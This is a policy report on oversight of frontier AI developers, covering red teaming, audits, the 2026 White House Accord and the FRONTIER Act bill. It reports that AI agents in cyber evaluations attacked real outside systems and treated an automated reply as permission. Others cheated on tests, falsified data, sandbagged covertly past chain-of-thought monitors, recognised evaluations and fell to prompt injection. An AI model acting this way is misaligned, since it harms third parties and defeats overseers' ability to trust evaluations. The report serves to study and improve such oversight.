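# Policy options for frontier AI oversight: external red teaming, audit committees, incident investigation, an oversight commission and public safety research

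## Why outside oversight is proposed, and the five instruments

Frontier AI oversight is the checking of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time (frontier models). Laws usually define a frontier model by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, and many add a revenue threshold for the company. Frontier developers have so far done much of the checking themselves. Lawmakers, researchers and some of the developers' executives now want outsiders to do part of it. Their proposals draw on five instruments: compulsory testing by outsiders, internal audit under a committee of the board, outside investigation of incidents, a dedicated public oversight body, and public money for safety research.

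### The information and incentive problem

A developer knows things about its models that outsiders cannot easily find out. Its staff see the training data, the early versions, the tests that went badly and the logs of what a model did when employees used it before release, while outsiders see only the finished product and what the company chooses to publish. The National Law Review, a legal news site, argues that because of this gap, regulators may lack the knowledge to judge the companies' work, and a rule that prescribes every technical safeguard could soon be out of date.

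Several developers publish a safety framework, a written policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks serious efforts but objects that each company sets its own thresholds and decides how transparent to be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* warns that the developer can end up as both the creator and the main assessor of the same technology.

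Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Her institute supports compulsory audits, so she is not a neutral source. The same problem could also limit outside oversight, because if the developer's own engineers cannot explain a model's behaviour, an outsider with all of their records may not be able to either.

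A developer knows more about its system than outsiders do and is best placed to estimate the risk of an accident. This would matter less if its interests matched everyone else's. Suppose (the figures are invented) that another month of safety work would cost a company $200 million in lost sales and remove a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so the month is worth the cost to society. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, and courts may not trace all of the harm back to it. If it would pay only $10 billion, its expected loss is $100 million, and releasing immediately is more profitable. Economists call the other $40 billion an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Competition makes the delay more expensive, since a rival may take the company's customers.

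Reputation, lawsuits and nervous customers all push a developer towards care, and these pressures may sometimes be enough, but events in 2026 made them harder to rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Reuters reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The incident that caused the most alarm came in July, when a large number of agents entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, without authorisation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

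None of this settles how much oversight is right. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. The worry is reasonable, because compliance costs that a large company can easily absorb could put a new one out of business.

### Where each instrument acts

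A company trains a model, uses it internally, and then releases it. Sometimes an incident follows, and ideally developers and governments learn from it and change what they do.

External red teaming is adversarial testing of a model and its safeguards by people who do not work for the developer. The testers might try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and they report what worked. They do most of this testing shortly before release, but they can start while the model is in internal use or test again after release. If red teaming is compulsory, the law requires the developer to give the testers access.

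An internal audit unit tests the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. An audit committee of independent directors oversees this unit and any external auditors. The unit and the committee can both work from the first day of a model's training, which matters for models that the company uses internally and has not announced.

External incident investigation begins after something goes wrong. Investigators from outside the company collect logs, question staff and establish the causes. Several statutes require developers to report a "critical safety incident", though they define the term differently. Developers may not have to report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, even though investigators can learn as much from them as from accidents.

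A public oversight body could act at any stage. It could set testing rules before release, receive incident reports afterwards, and penalise companies at any point in between. Some proposals call for an interagency commission made up of the heads or delegates of existing agencies, while others call for a new agency with its own staff.

Public funding of safety research pays scientists outside the frontier developers to work out how to test, understand and control models. It belongs to the learning stage of the timeline, and its results come into use when the next model is trained. It does not check any company directly, but the other four instruments depend on it because testers can only use methods that already exist.

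### Testing a model, auditing a company, investigating an event

Public debate tends to use "audit" for all outside checking, which hides real differences in what the checker looks at.

| Activity | Object | Question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | A model and its safeguards | What can it do, and can someone defeat the safeguards? | Findings about one version of the model |
| Audit | A company's claims or controls | Do they meet a stated standard? | A reported opinion |
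| Investigation | An event | What happened, and why? | An account of the causes |

A developer might promise in its safety framework to monitor its models' network access during training. A red team would try to get the model to reach a forbidden server. An auditor would check whether the monitor ran throughout training, who read its alerts and what that person did about them. If a model had reached such a server, an investigator would reconstruct the route from the logs.

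A good result on one of these checks is weak evidence about the others. A model can behave perfectly during red teaming while the monitor is switched off. An auditor can correctly confirm that a company fully follows its framework even if the framework's thresholds are far too lax. An audit also needs a standard, and an auditor who has only the company's own policy can confirm little more than that the company follows it.

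### Five questions to ask of any checker

Each of the five instruments comes in strong and weak versions. The differences mostly come down to five questions:

1. Is the checker independent? What counts is who chooses it, who pays it, and who can dismiss it after an unwelcome finding.
2. What can it see? Access runs from the public version of a model, through versions with the safeguards off, to training records, internal logs and staff.
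3. What can it compel? Some checkers can only ask. Others can demand documents and testimony, order a repair or hold up a release.
4. Is it able enough? Frontier testing takes scarce skills, computing power and time with the model, and a legal right of access is worth little to a body that cannot interpret what it receives.
5. Who learns the result? A finding may stop with the managers responsible for the problem, or go on to the board, the government, other developers or the public.

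A checker can do well on one question and badly on another, as with the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models that the federal government set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a reported 30-day review window, during which submitted models are kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who gains access. This looks strong on the second question, but the framework looks poor on the fifth because the government kept the rules private. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them. Some smaller companies that work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also complained that they could not tell whether they were able to submit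 a model.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The main public promise from the American industry is a one-page document. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, hence the title.)

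Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI is the sixth company, and accounts differ on who signed for it. The Hindustan Times names its president, Greg Brockman, while the Associated Press names its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

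The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and then sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
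2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also say they will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

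Layers two and four amount to internal audit with an audit committee. The third covers external audit and perhaps red teaming, depending on what "evaluator" means. No layer provides for outside incident investigations, a public oversight body or research funding.

The Accord has no legal force. It imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, as the National Law Review points out; Trump called it "morally binding". Its wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares it with the agreements that CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, negotiates with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The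 writer, who worked at CFIUS, says any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can show that a company has broken them. He finds a firm "will" only in the promise to hold meetings. That reading is slightly too harsh, since the text also says "each of our companies are committed to doing this", although it sets no date or measure of success for that commitment.

The Accord leaves most of the five questions unanswered. It sets no test of an auditor's independence or competence, no minimum access and no duty to publish, and it doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Tom Wheeler, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The National Law Review calls the gaps understandable in so short a document and says the Accord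 may matter more as a model for later legislation.

The precedent for that hope is not encouraging. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that these included security testing "carried out in part by independent experts" and public reporting of flaws. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the White House had no exact outline for holding the companies to account. Eight more companies joined that September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action. Three years later the federal government's next accord with the industry was again voluntary. It added the internal team and the board committee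 but omitted the promise of public reporting, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Bills that would make some of these checks compulsory were circulating in Congress in early December 2026.

### Could the FTC enforce a voluntary promise?

A company that makes a voluntary promise in public can face legal consequences for breaking it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A legal commentary on the 2023 commitments, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, argued that the FTC could act against companies that broke them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the same argument about the Accord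 and considers this a strength, because the industry keeps its flexibility while the government can still punish bad faith.

The strength of the FTC's case would depend on exactly what the company promised. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls but had hired nobody, the case would be fairly simple. If it hired a friendly auditor for a two-day visit, the FTC would have to show that the visit fell short of a promise that left "audit" undefined. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit report would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed. The FTC can punish a false statement about safety after the event, but the Accord gives it no power to stop a release.

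On 30 September, the day after the signing, a senior official confirmed that the FTC was broadly investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). This is evidence that the agency is interested in AI safety, but not yet that it is willing to enforce the Accord, which was too new for anyone to have broken it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubts that the investigation will achieve much. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she points out that the agency's current chair has said that the president alone decides what it does. But Ferguson and Trump have both said that they will enforce existing law strictly against bad conduct, as Baker Botts reports, and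 Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force.

Even determined FTC enforcement of deception law would give companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because the law penalises companies for specific promises that they fail to keep. A developer that promises only "robust" controls gives the agency much less to check than one that publishes a detailed testing schedule.

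## How external red teaming works and what its results show

### One exercise from start to finish

Outside testers begin by choosing a specific threat, because they can't test a model for danger in general. For its hardest cyber test of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, chose a model taking over a well-defended company network without human help. AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

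The choice of threat limits what the test can show. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that every evaluation assumes that the testers have thought of the threats that matter, that their task is a fair stand-in for the real harm, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. They want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, but they think developers cannot yet defend many of them well. Zero Energy, for instance, had no cloud services, no real users and no security staff on watch, though most real companies have all three.

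Next, the testers and the developer agree on which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and with which protections. A developer usually protects a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that outside testers get at least a version without the classifiers and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. For Zero Energy, AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards off.

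The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The checklist advises testers to give the model tools such as a web browser, allow many attempts, and check the transcripts for runs that failed for trivial reasons, such as a broken tool. Results also depend on the computing budget. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it allowed 100 million tokens per run (a token is a word or part of one) and found that the model was still improving when it reached the limit. On Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of the model's successes as failures.

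Refusals can also hide a model's ability, as two biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show. OpenAI ran both tests itself, using questions that outside specialists wrote or helped to write. The first test had 322 virology problems from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. OpenAI's warning line was 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct answers, so it exceeded the line either way. The second test had 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, built with Gryphon Scientific, and a warning line of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals counted as correct, so whether it exceeded the line depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. Testers with a helpful-only version would not have to guess how well the model could answer the questions it refused.

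Red teams test safeguards separately, with the protections on, by trying to get forbidden help from the product as customers will use it. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, an account of the institute's December 2025 trends report. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's rules across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The attacker's effort is the useful result here, since a pass-or-fail test would not have shown this progress.

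Models cheat, which complicates scoring even when a computer can check for success, such as control of a particular machine. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists searching online for the solution and attacking systems outside the target among the common tactics. Counting such runs as successes overstates what the model can do. Testers therefore have to read how the model got its answer, which takes far longer than counting successes.

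After scoring, the testers report their results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes reporting principles meant to help readers interpret results consistently and compare those of different testers. AISI's account of Zero Energy is a good example of such reporting. It disclosed the gaps in the simulated network and AISI's own mistake in misconfiguring a router, which gave the models a better starting position than intended.

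If testers find a flaw, the developer repairs it and somebody tests again. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra and had its automated attackers look for new ones. Both steps are necessary because a repair may stop the reported attack but not a similar one. A model can need retesting even when nobody has found a flaw. AISI's 2024 guidance lists the triggers, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, and an outsider's discovery of a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

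### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

A tester with an ordinary public account has the same access as an attacker. If she gets the model to give forbidden help, other people can too. If she fails, she learns much less, because the model may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but be blocked by a filter that someone more patient will get past.

Testing a version with the safeguards off shows whether a model has a dangerous ability that the public version might refuse to use. AISI found that two Astra models could take over its simulated network, which it could not have learned from a model that refused to start. But this kind of access does not show what a criminal could do with the public product. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, according to AISI, an attacker would still have to deal with the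 developer's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and outpace any security team on duty. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a product is needs tests of both the model's ability and the protection around it.

Testers can get some evidence about why a model acted as it did from its "chain of thought", the reasoning that current models write out before they act. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. They had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about whether GPT-5 behaved well because it had noticed the test.

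These traces are becoming less informative. In tests that OpenAI published with Astra, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem the model could solve with no written reasoning. Astra's "time horizon", the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its own reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A model that can reason without writing, and can control what it does write, could produce a tidy trace that tells a tester little about how it reached its answer. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice, and did not claim that it does.

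The deepest access covers the training itself. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues for "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training tasks, what the developer rewarded, and how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo reasons that a finished model that behaves well might have lost a bad habit or learned to hide it, and the two look the same from outside. Earlier checkpoints could show when the bad behaviour disappeared and what the developer was rewarding at the time. The approach has no track record yet, and Apollo has an interest in promoting it because it intends to carry out such assessments itself. Still, it's hard to see how a test of the final model alone could show whether the habit was lost or hidden.

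### Results from 2026

In July, AISI compared an existing simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber classifiers off and with internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

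The worst sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people will install. An agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

AISI then built a repeatable simulation of this situation, with other language models standing in for the internet. The tested model got a hard cyber challenge, a record of failed attempts and internet access that seemed to be on by accident. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, received an automated reply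 telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as permission.

OpenAI's system card, published three and a half weeks before AISI's post, gives different numbers for the same evaluation. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither the card nor Help Net Security explains how the 12% relates to the 29.2%, and the two figures may cover different sets of scenarios. One clearer instruction removed almost all of the misbehaviour, so users who write instructions less carefully are more likely to encounter it.

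OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order to AISI's simulation, where Astra went out of scope more often than Sol. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard cyber problems and planted a decoy, a separate system they had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be true because the situations differ, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's tests would have got a misleadingly simple picture. This is perhaps the best argument in the 2026 results for letting outsiders design their own tests.

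December's Zero Energy results were clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while Sol never succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports weaker results for GPT-6 Astra on a different set of challenges. It did better than Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels but failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the top level.

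Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, tested whether instructions hidden in a web page or document could redirect Astra into harmful acts such as stealing data, a weakness engineers call indirect prompt injection. Using 1,810 attacks and 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against Sol. The improvement is large, but the attacks came from contests held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, and an attacker who works on Astra directly may do better.

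### How much a run without failures can rule out

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen none want to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to reject any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the limit is where

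(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 122 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 2.5%, or one run in 40.

That is not very reassuring for a product with millions of users. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about an 11.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹²²) of appearing at least once in 122 runs, so testers would miss it almost nine times out of ten. If the public gave the model a million comparable tasks a day (an invented figure), it would fail about a thousand times a day. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the failure at least once. The median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $429, so 3,000 runs would cost roughly $1.3 million for one scenario.

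Apollo's test of Astra shows why large samples are useful. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times, but that was enough because Sol falsified data in 36 of those runs. Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. The 3/*n* rule puts the rate under those conditions below 0.015%.

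In the July test, the five models with no incidents had 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. The approximation is too rough for so few runs, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 28% for nine runs. A model with nine clean runs could therefore misbehave as often as Mythos 5 did without the test showing it.

The July runs were also not independent. One agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained line of activity, so "10 of 122" is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would misbehave. Runs can also lack independence because they share a prompt. If testers run a single task with a single prompt 122 times, they learn a lot about that prompt, but the bound doesn't apply to other prompts. AISI changed the failure rate by a factor of 30 by rewording one instruction.

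### Other reasons to discount a clean result

Repeating a test won't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and AISI describes it as a key issue in model evaluations. Apollo found that at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. These figures exclude any cases in which the model suspected a test but didn't write that down. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

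Testers can try to make their simulations more realistic, but models are good at finding clues. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took steps to hide where it was. According to AISI's summary, the agent still named the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research timeline.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it could catch this by telling Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. No one has shown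 Astra doing this unprompted in a real evaluation. Still, a low score on a dangerous-capability test used to be fairly good evidence of low capability, and it is now somewhat weaker evidence.

Short testing windows make external red teaming harder. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. AISI ran out of time to check how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving when it acts as an agent, where monitoring matters most. With more time, both might have rewritten the scenarios that Astra had recognized as tests.

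The released model may not be the one that the testers had. Apollo, for example, tested a "near-final" version of Astra. Even if the model doesn't change after release, users keep finding better ways to use it. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve on its Zero Energy results. A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and nobody knows how much more it could do.

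### What a found flaw proves, and whether anyone acts on it

Defenders of red teaming can reasonably answer most of these criticisms by pointing out that a single successful attack is strong evidence of a problem, even though a clean result is weak evidence of safety. Small samples can also be informative when attacks succeed. Twelve successes in twelve runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy above 78%, by the same calculation as before. Some findings are useful without statistics. During Irregular's tests, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, which exist whether or not it knew it was being tested.

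The reply is weaker for findings about how a model chooses to behave. AISI saw that Astra considered many times that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its environment is simulated, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI counters that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted on real systems, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little reassurance. Follow-up experiments on this were still under way when OpenAI published the card.

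The clearest example of outside findings leading to a change is the repair of flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the product in July 2025. Its staff had learned how the system was built through early access, and they attacked it after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI credits this work and joint testing of its biological safeguards with improving security. The account comes from the company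 that received the help, but a company has little reason to invent vulnerabilities in its own product.

In that case, it took a second look to show that the flaws were not harmless, and a tester with only three days might have recorded them as harmless.

Evidence that an outside test has delayed a release is harder to find. AISI tested Astra before its public release and saw it attack simulated third parties. OpenAI published the finding in the system card and released the model the same day, with safeguards designed to block such behaviour and monitoring of every use involving tools. That decision may have been reasonable, since AISI had tested the model without those protections. It also shows that in voluntary testing at present, the company decides how to act on the testers' findings.

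### When the test itself causes harm

From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in AISI's evaluation acted against outsiders, the kind of event that evaluations exist to prevent. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

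AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several that they could not, but left out how they could use the internet.

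On the day AISI published its report, a private testing firm also disclosed that models had targeted outside systems, and some of the attempts in the two disclosures succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during its cyber evaluations. Help Net Security reports that in those evaluations, a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that month also came from a cyber evaluation, this one run by OpenAI itself.

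AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but misjudged what they would do with it, whereas Anthropic's evaluations were connected to the internet by mistake. Better configuration checks would therefore have helped Anthropic more than AISI. In AISI's case, the final safeguard was a volunteer maintainer who read the code carefully, and the institute concedes that several instances were close calls.

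AISI has since said it will grant internet access only where someone can justify it, watch evaluations in real time with the power to block an action, and check that each task has a legitimate solution. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The router mistake in that test distorted a result but this time hurt nobody. It shows that configuration errors still get through at a capable and well-funded institute.

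If the law required outside testing, more organisations would run more tests on stronger models with their protections removed, and some of those organisations would have less experience than AISI. The rules for who may test would therefore need to cover containment as well as skill at finding flaws. However, strict containment can make results harder to interpret. AISI's September simulation could not hurt anyone because nothing in it was real, but for the same reason AISI could not be sure that Astra would behave the same way outside it.

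## Laws and bills that require outside testing and audits

No U.S. federal law yet requires frontier developers to let outsiders test their models or audit their controls. The European Union has a partial requirement, several U.S. states have passed frontier safety laws, and members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic have all proposed a federal one.

### The parts of a mandate

A law that requires outside checks must specify who is subject to them, when they happen, what standard the checker applies, who receives the findings, and what happens if the findings are bad. The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

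The bill covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers with higher revenue and AI spending have further duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government.

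A developer must meet both financial thresholds to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would be exempt from the audit, even if it was using a dangerous model internally. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover that laboratory because it applies to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

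The FRONTIER Act would also let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them makes sense as today's largest training runs become routine. But training methods are becoming more efficient, so a later model could reach the same dangerous abilities with less computing power and not be covered by the law.

Most of the bill's checks run on a fixed schedule, with an audit every year and an IVO report at least every six months. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. None of these provisions requires an outside test before release, so a developer could release a new model shortly after one assessment and not receive the next regular report for months.

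The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, which must meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary writes, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's protections are good enough. The IVO's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that the model materially contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must involve help with a weapon, serious harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

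This balancing test is clear in principle but very hard to apply. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and that its worst plausible accident would cost $1 trillion. The break-even chance of an accident is 1 in 50. At 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes easily, while at 1 in 40 the expected harm is $25 billion and it fails. Even 122 test runs without a failure would only put the failure rate in that test below about 1 in 40, and the chance of a real disaster is much harder to estimate. The assessor must also estimate the benefits, which the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

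The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

If the report is unfavorable, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must pass the opinion to the Under Secretary. A developer that refuses to hire an IVO, withholds access or fails to respond faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. However, the bill sets no penalty for having inadequate protections, or for responding that the company will do very little about them. It tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when correction becomes compulsory, but its penalty clause does not mention those rules. Unless a catastrophe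 is imminent, the bill relies mainly on publicity to get weak safeguards fixed.

A violation that lasted a year could cost a company $365 million in fines. That is about a fifth of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, but less than 1% for one that takes in $50 billion a year.

### How the laws and proposals compare

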